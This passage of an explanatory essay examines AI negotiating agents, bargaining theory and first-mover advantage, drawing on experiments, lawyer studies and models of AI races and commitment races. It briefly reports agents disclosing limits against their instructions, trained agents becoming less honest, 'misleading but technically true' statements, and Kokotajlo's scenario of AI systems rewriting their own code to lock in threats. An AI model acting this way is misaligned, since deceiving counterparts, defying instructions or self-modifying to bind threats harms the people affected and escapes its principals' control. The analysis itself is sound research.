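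When neither side had the list, buyers scored 0.650 on average and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had it, the buyer's average rose to 0.719, the seller's fell to 0.402, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 trials per condition, the buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the seller's loss might be due to chance. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much. The cautious conclusion is that having the list did not help. These experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which are older than the models in the previous study.

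### Conceding without getting anything back

In their written reasoning, the agents in the car experiment identified the other side's priorities early, and by the middle of the negotiation they were mostly correct. Yet they tended to give the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. A shrewd seller who learns that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior will charge more for it. But when these sellers conceded on the interior or the type of vehicle, the final price differed by less than $1,000, on average, from the price when the buyer conceded.

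Cosentino and colleagues found that the better-informed side got the least back for its concessions. When they required each agent, before every offer, to name something it would give up and something it wanted in exchange, individual offers looked more strategic. But the final deals were no more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to reach a deal.

An uninformed opponent who asks for too much can leave the informed side worse off. Suppose a seller would take $1.50 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2.50. The seller knows only that the buyer's limit is between $2.10 and $3.00, so she might start at $2.80. A buyer who knows her minimum could stay near $1.60 and wait for her to come down. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think their informed agents instead moved towards the other side's high demand. If this buyer got 35% of the $1.00 surplus, as their informed buyers typically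 did, he would pay $2.15. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did.

Some agents reveal their secret price limits to the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Sellers running on three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Two of the models typically settled at exactly $225,000, while people in the same situation settled at about $230,000.

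The newer agents in the rice and soap experiment were more guarded. An AI judge scored the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The other side was often inclined to believe the informed agents, but the informed agents still got less than half the surplus.

Secrecy, which in theory protects an informed bargainer, would not help much here because much of the damage comes from the informed agent's own concessions. Better training might help. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus. As an informed buyer, it then moved prices in its favour by almost half of the surplus, compared with the same model before training. When one version trained as an informed seller faced a buyer without this training, the average price was higher than the item was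 worth to the buyer. The trained agents also became less honest.

A leader with better information and a negotiator trained to use it could therefore do much better than these off-the-shelf agents. Each training run took up to about 200 hours of processor time, which any government or large company could easily afford. But training also requires access to a model that can be retrained, which a follower might not have if its supplier offers only a finished service.

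### How far this applies to diplomacy

There is little direct evidence about AI in diplomacy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI systems on statecraft. Seven of those used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. Governments may have run classified tests that such a search would miss.

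An international setting can also be little more than a label. In one scenario of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents represent nations but are scored only in points. Board games have richer play, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports that language models' tactics differ substantially from those of human players.

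*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) presents a more detailed simulation, in which six countries bargain once a year over tariffs and shares of trade. One type of agent runs three countries and another type runs the other three. The simulation calculates how much each exporter can deliver and scores the effect on each country's economy. One side could have the better negotiator even when both used the same model. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but one type also had software that stored past deals, kept a profile of each counterpart and reviewed how earlier agreements had turned out. This type averaged 68.8 points against a range of opponents, compared with 57.1 for an agent that was only instructed to reason step by step.

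Practice made the difference larger. Over 20 games against the same opponent, the agent with the extra software improved from 58.2 points to 73.2, while a version that forgot everything between games reached only 65.2. A leader might gain this kind of experience before a follower gets the same tool, although the opponent in these games could not learn between games. Kong and colleagues designed both the simulation and the winning agent, and warn that the simulation is not a model of real diplomacy. The average scores don't show whether the winning countries gained at the others' expense.

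Foreign ministries could still learn from Project Deal that a party with a weaker agent may see nothing wrong with a deal, because it never sees the one a better agent would have made. A ministry could look for this problem by running the same practice negotiation with several models and comparing the deals, but only if it had access to the better models.

We can infer very little about treaties from the size of the price effects. Diplomats would normally review an agent's offers, and a legislature might have to approve the result. Pozniak and Sania also note that governments pursue security, legitimacy and political survival as well as economic gain, and that how negotiators build trust can matter as much as the terms they reach. A single score for the surplus leaves out most of these factors.

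The buying and selling experiments also measure only skill within a fixed bargaining range, not a lead in power. They end once the two sides agree, but a hegemonic outcome also depends on who can change the terms later. Kong and colleagues' simulation runs for several years, but it doesn't include agreements that countries can renegotiate, which they leave for future work.

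## If every side has the same tools, do they reach more agreements or cancel each other out?

In Project Deal, people with the stronger agent got better prices from people with the weaker one. If everyone had the stronger agent, that advantage would disappear, and whether anyone would be better off would depend on what the agents do. Both sides can gain when their tools create value, but when both use them to claim value, the efforts roughly cancel out and each side still has to pay for its tool. The closest evidence comes from human disputes in which one side, both sides or neither hired a lawyer. There are also a few experiments with AI agents and a large body of theory, which identifies one obstacle to agreement that better negotiators cannot remove.

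### Claiming tools and creating tools

In the earlier example, two states each gain 10 units by settling instead of fighting. Here they can also use tools, and running one uses up 1 unit. A claiming tool moves 8 units from the other state to its user, unless the other state has one too. A creating tool finds something extra to trade, which adds 6 units to the surplus, 3 for each state. The table shows each state's gain compared with fighting, after subtracting the unit used to run its tool, with A's gain first.

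| | B has no tool | B has the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A has no tool | 10 and 10 | Claiming: 2 and 17. Creating: 13 and 12 |
| A has the tool | Claiming: 17 and 2. Creating: 12 and 13 | Claiming: 9 and 9. Creating: 15 and 15 |

Each state wants the claiming tool whatever the other does, because 17 is better than 10 and 9 is better than 2. So both get it, and both end up with 9 when they could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both held back. Each state also wants the creating tool whatever the other does, but when both get it, they both end up with 15.

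Whether a leader gains from sharing also depends on the kind of tool. When B gets the same tool as A, A loses 8 units if it is the claiming tool and gains 3 if it is the creating tool. A real AI delegate would probably do some claiming and some creating, so a leader could have reasons both for and against letting its rival catch up.

### Lawyers in New Jersey

From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey settled pay disputes with its police and firefighters by final-offer arbitration. The union and the employer each proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two proposals. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) covers 814 of these cases and records which sides had a lawyer. The table shows how often the employer won.

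| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer without a lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer with a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer helped a lot when the other side had none. But when both sides had one, the employer won about as often as when neither did (the rates were 41% and 45%, a difference that could be chance). After adjusting for what each side asked for, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer raised a side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

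Lawyers' fees were small compared with what was at stake. Unions typically paid about $5,000 per case and employers up to $15,000. A permanent 1% pay rise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time, and having a lawyer shifted the rise that arbitrators favoured by more than 2 percentage points. A lawyer would have been worth hiring even for a group of only five to ten employees, so each side faced the same incentives as with the claiming tool.

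The original 1993 version, by Ashenfelter and Bloom alone, found these incentives but did not examine whether people acted on them. The later version suggests they slowly did. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases between 1990 and 1995. By the end of that period, unions and employers each used lawyers in about 90% of cases.

When a Pittsburgh court sent civil claims to arbitration, plaintiffs won 60% of what they claimed if neither side had a lawyer and 65% if both did. If the plaintiff's lawyer took the usual third, the plaintiff would have kept only 43% of the claim. Going without a lawyer was still risky, because plaintiffs without one won 24% when the other side had one.

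None of these studies assigned lawyers at random. For example, if lawyers turn away weak cases, their clients will win more often regardless of the lawyers' skill. The New Jersey disputes were also about a single number, which left lawyers little room to create value, and the lawyers were trying to persuade an arbitrator, not the other side. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers could increase the total value to be shared in disputes over several issues. They also found one useful effect, which later disappeared. In the early years, employers with lawyers offered rises about half a percentage point higher, perhaps because the lawyers corrected unrealistic expectations.

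The cases lasted months, and either side could hire a lawyer after seeing that the other had done so. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that if the second side could always respond instantly, hiring first would bring no advantage, and so there would be no dilemma. The value of a claiming tool therefore lies in what its user can win before the other side catches up.

### Agents with reputations

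Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argued that lawyers might instead help their clients cooperate. Their example is a lawsuit over $100 in which each party can either hand over all its relevant information or hide whatever is unfavourable. If both are open, they get $50 each. If both hide things, each spends $15 uncovering some of what the other has hidden, and they end up with $35 each. If only one hides things, that party gets $70 and the open one gets $15. Whatever the other party does, each does better by hiding things, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

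The two parties will probably never face each other in court again, but their lawyers may meet many times. A lawyer known for openness would lose that reputation, and the business it brings, by hiding evidence for one client. A client can therefore make a believable promise to be open by choosing such a lawyer. If both clients do this, they can get $50 each, even though they could not have trusted each other directly.

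Gilson and Mnookin think this can break down in two ways. The lawyers may work together to prolong the dispute and collect more fees, or a client may persuade a previously cooperative lawyer to hide something just this once. They found patterns of cooperation among some leading family lawyers in California, but reported a widespread view that commercial litigation had become more adversarial.

An AI agent might be even better than a lawyer at carrying a reputation from one negotiation to the next. The same model could take part in thousands of negotiations, and its developer would have a lot to lose if people caught the model cheating. But each side would need to know that the other was really using that model, without secret instructions. A government that built its own agent would have no outside developer with a reputation to lose.

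### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Even two excellent negotiators can miss a deal that would benefit both, because neither wants to reveal the worst terms they would accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem.

Suppose a seller has an item worth *s* to her and *b* to a buyer, and each knows only their own value. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars. Trade is worthwhile whenever *b* is greater than *s*, which happens half the time. If they traded every time it was worthwhile, their combined gain would average 1/6, counting the times they don't trade as zero.

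The buyer and seller now report their values to a mediator, who sets a price halfway between the two reports, or calls off the sale if the buyer's report is lower. If *s* is 0.40 and *b* is 0.60, honest reports lead to a price of 0.50. But the buyer could report 0.50 and pay only 0.45, and the seller has a similar incentive to overstate her value. In the standard solution of this game, the seller reports two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer reports two-thirds of his plus 1/12, so they trade only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. In the example, she asks for about 0.52, he offers about 0.48, and they lose a deal worth 0.20.

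A cleverer mediator could remove the incentive to lie by basing each side's price only on the other side's report. The buyer would pay the seller's reported value, 0.40, and the seller would receive the buyer's, 0.60. They would trade whenever it was worthwhile, but the mediator would lose 0.20 on this sale, which is the entire gain from the trade.

The theorem shows that no other scheme avoids such a loss:

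1. A buyer can always pretend that the item is worth less to him than it is. An honest scheme has to leave him at least as well off as he would be if he pretended.
2. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value *b* trades with probability *b*. Each small increase in his value therefore raises the gain he must be allowed to keep by that increase times *b*. Adding these up from zero gives *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers.
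3. By the same reasoning, the seller must also keep 1/6 on average.
4. Together they need 1/3, but their trades produce only 1/6. Someone else would have to pay the difference.

Without that subsidy, the best possible scheme allows trade only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. A gap of size *d* has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) over the gaps where trade happens. This is 1/6 if every worthwhile deal goes through (*d* from 0 to 1) and 9/64, or about 84% as much, if trade requires a gap of at least 1/4. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain. The halfway price already achieves this average gain when both sides follow the standard solution, so a more sophisticated mediator could not improve on it.

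Two of the theorem's assumptions still hold with better tools, because the parties' values remain private and the parties still misreport them when it benefits them. A better delegate would misreport more skilfully. A mediator that keeps secrets perfectly doesn't help either, because the parties decide what to tell it. AI mediators could still find trades across several issues, as in the fishery example, but they couldn't make every worthwhile deal happen.

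The theorem also assumes that the parties can refuse to trade and don't know whether any deal is worthwhile. Rivals often know that some deal is, because fighting is wasteful. Suppose both states agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the only secret is how much fighting would harm each of them. Both would then prefer a 60–40 split to fighting, however large or small that harm is, and a mediator could propose it without asking either side anything. If they disagree about the chance of winning, there may be no split that both are certain to prefer.

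### When silence gives the answer away

The theorem also assumes that nobody can check what the parties report, and verification can remove that assumption. A side that can prove a fact may find it hard to keep that fact secret, for reasons the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose an AI auditor grades suppliers' safety records from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. A supplier can show its grade to a customer or withhold it, but can't fake it. If customers assume that a supplier that withholds its grade has the average grade of 3, suppliers with a 4 or a 5 will show theirs. The remaining suppliers have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so suppliers with a 3 will also show theirs. The average among the rest then falls to 1.5, so suppliers with a 2 do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with only the suppliers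 with a 1 withholding their grade, so customers can infer what it is.

The same logic applies to outside options in a negotiation. A seller with a good written offer from someone else will show it to the buyer. A seller who shows nothing probably has no such offer, so the buyer can offer her less. The buyer no longer has to guess the seller's limit, so fewer deals fail. But sellers with poor alternatives can no longer pass for sellers with good ones, and they might well prefer that nobody could prove what offers they have.

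Unravelling works fully only if showing the evidence is cheap and harmless and the other side knows the evidence exists. When only a few suppliers can afford an auditor, a supplier that discloses nothing may have no grade to show. Once all suppliers have access to auditors, that explanation no longer holds. Wide access could therefore make disclosure almost compulsory without any rule requiring it.

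Some things would stay secret. An auditor can check a written offer or a safety record, but it can't easily check how badly a government wants a piece of territory. States would also keep hiding weapons that depend on surprise.

### Closing deals and winning shares

Tests of AI negotiators often report how many deals they close, which reveals little about who benefits. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often an agent reaches a deal when one is possible and what share of the surplus it gets when it does. An agent that closes 95% of possible deals captures 57% of the available surplus if it takes 60% of the surplus in each deal, but only 28.5% if it takes 30%.

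Zhang and colleagues ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 negotiations against a simulated opponent. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much surplus they won. The opponent followed fixed rules, so the test compares agents fairly but can't show what happens when both sides improve.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 bargain with each other and with copies of themselves. Across 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods, the models' average deal rates ranged from 86% to 98% when a deal was possible. The buyer's share of the surplus varied much more, from under 12% in one pairing to almost 62% in another. Better negotiators differed from weaker ones mainly in how much of the surplus they claimed, although the weakest buyer also closed the fewest deals.

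Two sides using the same model did not always split the surplus evenly. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 divided it almost equally, but when OpenAI's o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 68%. The seller named the first price, and o3 typically asked for about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the other models. Equal tools can therefore preserve or even increase the advantage one side gets from its position.

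The high deal rates don't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The size of the losses depends on how the two sides' limits are distributed, and the theorem assumes that both sides misreport their limits whenever doing so benefits them. Agents that bargain less shrewdly may close more deals, so improving their bargaining could reduce the number of agreements.

Something like this happened when Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to imitate a stronger model's negotiations. Before training, it closed 97% of possible deals as a seller against GPT-4.1 and took 39% of the surplus in them. After training, it held out for better prices and closed only 49%. Trained sellers took at most 68% of the surplus in any price range. Even at that share, this seller would have captured about a third of the total available surplus, down from 38% before training, so its tougher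 bargaining left both sides worse off.

A second stage of training rewarded the model for its share of the surplus, with no such reward when talks failed. The model then closed 99% of deals, but its share fell back to 40%. Bergemann and colleagues think the reward pushed it towards closing deals at the expense of good terms. They did not test two trained copies against each other, so we don't know whether two tough agents would deadlock. But the result suggests that the effect of equal access depends partly on what developers reward their agents for.

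### New deals, and who sets the menu

These experiments start with two parties already negotiating. Many worthwhile deals never get that far because finding the other side, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost too much. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of these transaction costs. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, also predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs.

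In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent quotes a price to let the truck through, and the truck's agent either pays or finds another route. Suppose the shortcut saves the company $2 and the family would accept $1. Nobody would negotiate over that today, but two agents could do it at a cost of a fraction of a cent. Even if misreporting lost them 16% of the possible gain, as in the Myerson–Satterthwaite example, both sides together would still be better off than they are today, when no deal happens.

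Deals that need many people's consent are harder to reach because each person can hold out for more. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each owner would privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single offer at a common price. Krier thinks owners would then do best to answer honestly, but if everyone receives what the most reluctant owner demands, that owner can get more by exaggerating. He also proposes taxing people on the value they claim, which would discourage exaggeration.

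Krier hopes that easier organisation would help the weaker side most. Ten thousand residents can't easily bargain with a factory today, but their AI agents could form a coalition almost instantly and propose a single price.

The Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller is more pessimistic. In *Game Over* (2024), he accepts that if AI showed everyone the full bargaining range, an equal split would be the obvious deal and negotiations could be quick and fair. But he expects large businesses to have better tools and information. Even if everyone had the same information, he argues, these businesses could use their resources to improve their own alternatives to a deal and worsen everyone else's.

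His main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. The chatbot offered suppliers a fixed menu, such as longer notice before Walmart could end a contract in return for a discount or later payment. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers that took part and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. The terms were not very harsh, and Eidenmüller acknowledges that the menu created some value. Although Walmart did not know exactly what its suppliers wanted, it had the advantage of writing the menu, because most suppliers need Walmart more than it needs any one of them.

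Krier and Eidenmüller could both be right, since cheap agents could produce many new deals while the stronger party still sets the terms. In the truck example, the company pays because the family has the right to keep the truck off the street. If the company had the right to drive there, the family would have to pay it to stay away. Courts can decide who has which right within a country, but between rival states that often depends on what each could do without an agreement. Krier notes that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it, even when their agents coordinate perfectly.

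## What do formal models say about the advantage of moving first?

If powerful people could bind themselves, they could solve the problem Krier raised by promising to share the gains. But they could also bind themselves to a demand, so that the other side must accept it or get no deal. Economists have studied such demands since the 1930s, mostly through mathematical models and a few laboratory games. None of this work tests AI coordination tools, though some recent models deal with races to build AI.

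### Having a tool first and committing first

A first mover takes a step that it cannot easily undo, and its rival learns of the step before choosing its own. The party that has a tool first is not always the first mover. For example, one government could have the best AI negotiating agent for a year and commit to nothing, while a rival without one passes a law forbidding its diplomats to give up a province.

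Having a tool early could still make it easier to commit early. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the point that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. An AI delegate whose instructions nobody can change would make the commitment irreversible. An AI auditor could reliably inform the rival of the commitment, if the rival trusts the auditor. A forecasting system would help the leader decide what to demand, so the leader could take a position sooner.

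### Two firms in one market

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the classic model of moving first in 1934. In a simple version, two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price in dollars is 120 minus their total output, so each unit either firm adds lowers the price for both.

A firm earns the most by making half the difference between 120 and its rival's output. If both firms choose at the same time, each makes 40 units, because 40 is half of 120 − 40. The price is $40, and each firm earns $1,600.

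Now suppose one firm chooses its output first and cannot change it. If it makes *q* units, its rival will make half of 120 − *q*, which leaves a price of (120 − *q*)/2. The first mover's profit is *q*(120 − *q*)/2, which is largest when *q* is 60. The follower then makes 30 units. If an enforceable agreement limited both firms to 30 units, each would earn as much as the first mover does.

| | Outputs | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
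|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 40 and 40 | $40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| The first firm commits first | 60 and 30 | $30 | $1,800 | $900 |
| Enforceable equal agreement | 30 and 30 | $60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

MobLab, a company that makes classroom economics games, uses an equivalent example in a teaching note. If the leader and follower in this market cooperate, the leader loses nothing and the follower's profit doubles.

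However, the leader doesn't gain anything from an equal agreement either. Without an agreement, the leader earns $1,800 and the follower $900, while the most they can earn together is $3,600, so an equal agreement gives the entire $900 surplus to the follower. The leader could hold out for any profit up to $2,700, and if they split the surplus evenly, it would get $2,250 and the follower $1,350. The ability to commit shifts the bargaining range much as greater power does. When neither firm can move first, each firm's range is $1,600 to $2,000, and an equal agreement falls exactly in the middle.

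### What changes the result

The leader's indifference depends on several assumptions, of which enforcement is probably the most important. If the leader keeps to 30 units and nothing binds the follower, the follower's best response is to make 45. The follower then earns $2,025 and the leader $1,350. A leader that expects this will commit to 60 units instead, so better verification could make it willing to cooperate.

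The firms in this example also have equal costs. Suppose instead that each unit costs the follower $20, while the leader still pays nothing. The leader can now earn $2,450 by moving first and making 70 units, and the follower earns just $225. The most they could earn together is still $3,600, with the leader making everything and paying the follower a share. An equal split would give the leader $1,800, which is $650 less than it earns by moving first. A deal can still benefit both firms, but the follower can get at most $1,150 from it, because the leader can earn $2,450 without one.

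Adding followers makes no difference here. With two followers who choose at the same time, a first mover earns $1,200, also a third of $3,600.

The order can even favour the second mover if the firms choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose their products differ a little, and each sells 168 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. When they choose together, both charge $56 and earn $6,272. A first mover does best by charging $60, which earns it $6,300. Its rival then charges $57 and earns $6,498. The first mover earns slightly more than when both choose together, but it would have earned more by going second. This is consistent with a general result for games with a limited number of options. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit, including to a random choice with fixed odds, does at least as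 well as in the simultaneous game. The result doesn't guarantee that the leader does better than the follower.

Finally, the first mover has to be unable to back down. In the original market, once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader can earn more, $2,025, by cutting its output from 60 to 45. A follower that expects the cut will make more than 30. If both can keep revising their output, announcing 60 has no effect, and they end up making 40 each.

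### Offers and counter-offers

In most negotiations, the side that receives an offer can make a counteroffer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled this in 1982. In his model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus until one accepts, and both lose something from delay.

Suppose two states take turns proposing how to split a surplus, with one offer a month, and the surplus loses 10% of its value each month. Let the proposer's share be *x*. The responder could refuse and become the proposer next month, which would be worth 0.9*x* today. The proposer therefore offers exactly 0.9*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, which makes *x* about 52.6%. In general, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + *δ*) of the surplus, where *δ* is the fraction of the value that remains after each round. If the two states save 20 units by not fighting, the first proposer gets about 10.5 and the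 other gets about 9.5.

Faster offers shrink this advantage, because a party that refuses loses less by waiting for the next offer. If the same parties could make an offer every day, the first proposer would get 50.1%. AI delegates that exchange offers within seconds would gain almost nothing by going first.

The more patient side keeps an advantage however quickly the two sides exchange offers. If each month of delay reduces a deal's value by 5% for the leader and 10% for the follower, monthly offers give the leader 69% when it proposes first and 66% when it proposes second. With very frequent offers, the leader gets about 67% whoever proposes first. Liang and Xu's AI agents behaved broadly similarly, in that losses from delay affected their deals more than the choice of model did.

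In Rubinstein's model, both sides know the surplus and each other's patience, and either can make a counter-offer. If the first proposer could make one offer and refuse to consider a counter-offer, it could take almost the whole surplus. A leader with a faster delegate would therefore gain little from making the first offer, unless it could also commit to ending the talks if that offer were rejected.

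### Whether the follower can see the commitment

In Stackelberg's model, the follower sees exactly what the leader has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a tiny chance of the follower misperceiving the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller tested this with a small game based on two unequal firms. The table shows the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's payoff listed first.

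| | Follower makes a small amount | Follower makes a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a large amount | 4.80 and 2.40 | 1.60 and 0.80 |
| Leader makes a moderate amount | 6.40 and 3.20 | 3.20 and 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader picks "large", because the follower then picks "small" and the leader gets 4.80. If the leader picked "moderate", the follower would too, and the leader would get 3.20.

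Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will pick "large", it will dismiss a report of "moderate" as an error and still pick "small". But the leader would then do better by picking "moderate", which earns it 6.40, so the follower can't be certain that the leader will pick "large". The only stable pair of definite choices is for both to pick "moderate", which is also what happens if nobody moves first.

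Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring strategies that involve chance. In this game, the leader could pick "large" 99% of the time. A report of "moderate" is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower responds to it with "small" about half the time. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, and the leader averages about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. They also gave theoretical reasons to expect this outcome instead of Bagwell's.

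An experiment by Huck and Müller supported them. Students in Berlin played the game for five rounds with changing partners. With a 1% error rate, 19 of the 20 leaders picked "large" in the last round. With a 10% error rate, only 7 of 20 did so at first, but 14 did by the end, as did 9 of 11 in a separate ten-round session. The followers mostly treated the reports as accurate, and the leaders learned to rely on this.

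The students knew how common the errors were and that none were deliberate. A government reading a rival's announcement knows neither and has reason to suspect a bluff. Checking may also take money or effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small observation cost leaves the leader no better off than if nobody could see its choice. A follower that already expects a certain move has no reason to spend anything to confirm it, so the leader has no reason to make that move. As in Bagwell's case, the advantage returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. A leader might avoid this problem by supplying proof for free.

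A commitment therefore helps only if the follower can observe it, whereas a forecasting lead is often most useful while it is secret. A government that secretly locked its delegate's instructions would put no pressure on its rival, yet would still lose the chance to compromise. To use the commitment, it would have to reveal enough about the delegate to be believed, and this might also reveal something about its wider capabilities.

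### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, each side has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this rush could end very badly for advanced AI systems. In his argument, an agent that judges every option purely by its expected consequences will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. It therefore has reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. Both sides would do better to learn about each other first, but each risks letting the other commit first if it waits.

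In his example, two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they define fairness differently. Suppose two states, A and B, have 100 units to divide, and B can use at most 60 of them. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two gains, which is 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Since A could get 100 and B could get 60, A receives 62.5 and B 37.5. If A's system has committed to the second rule and B's to the first, they will demand 62.5 and 50. Both demands follow a respectable rule, but they total 112.5 units and neither system can back down.

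Kokotajlo considered the objection that such fights are rare among people. He replied that an AI system might commit itself by changing its own code, and that others might find the commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. Another objection is that an agent rash enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other bad arguments too, and so would be unlikely to become dangerous. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but didn't want to rely on it. He said he held his claims weakly and wasn't sure the problem was big.

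A clear lead could prevent this kind of clash. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares AI developers to two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If one friend visibly buys a ticket first, the other does best to buy one for the same concert, but if they buy at the same time, they may end up at different concerts. The group suggests that a close race is like buying at the same time, so coordination is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead. The leader then gets the outcome it prefers. This toy model leaves out rivals who would rather go alone than give in.

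The same article argues that developers may find it easier to agree before they have built the systems, because they don't yet know which rules would favour them and so have less to disagree about. By this reasoning, a forecasting tool that showed each side exactly what it stood to gain could make an early agreement harder.

### What rivals know about each other's progress

Rivals could also use forecasting and verification tools to learn how close each of them is to a dangerous technology. In an influential model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), this knowledge can increase the danger.

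In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

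With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close. This makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge in the first row. Public knowledge is safer in the second row, where capability matters less and the teams are less hostile.

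The model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by allowing for luck in a race between two states. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. With the values used in the paper, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy above a certain level of decisiveness, at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, public knowledge was safer, because a state that learned it was far behind had little reason to gamble.

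Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the American air force believed it was well behind. But the United States sped up instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They think credible information might have prevented the build-up. However, they chose their cases to illustrate the model, and decisiveness is hard to measure even in hindsight.

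In both models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high they can hold back in equilibrium, with a firm that is ahead pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can occur.

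Here, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until product release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by abandoning restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a related problem when the risk of disaster is high. Each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and if they can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to quit.

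Knowing a rival's progress can therefore lead competitors to rush in a race where each chooses only once, but can support restraint when they can watch each other and respond. An AI auditor that delivered one report just before the finish would be closer to the single-choice race. Continuous monitoring from early on would be closer to the case where rivals can respond, if each side could still slow down or speed up after seeing the results.

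## Why can a temporary lead make agreement harder?

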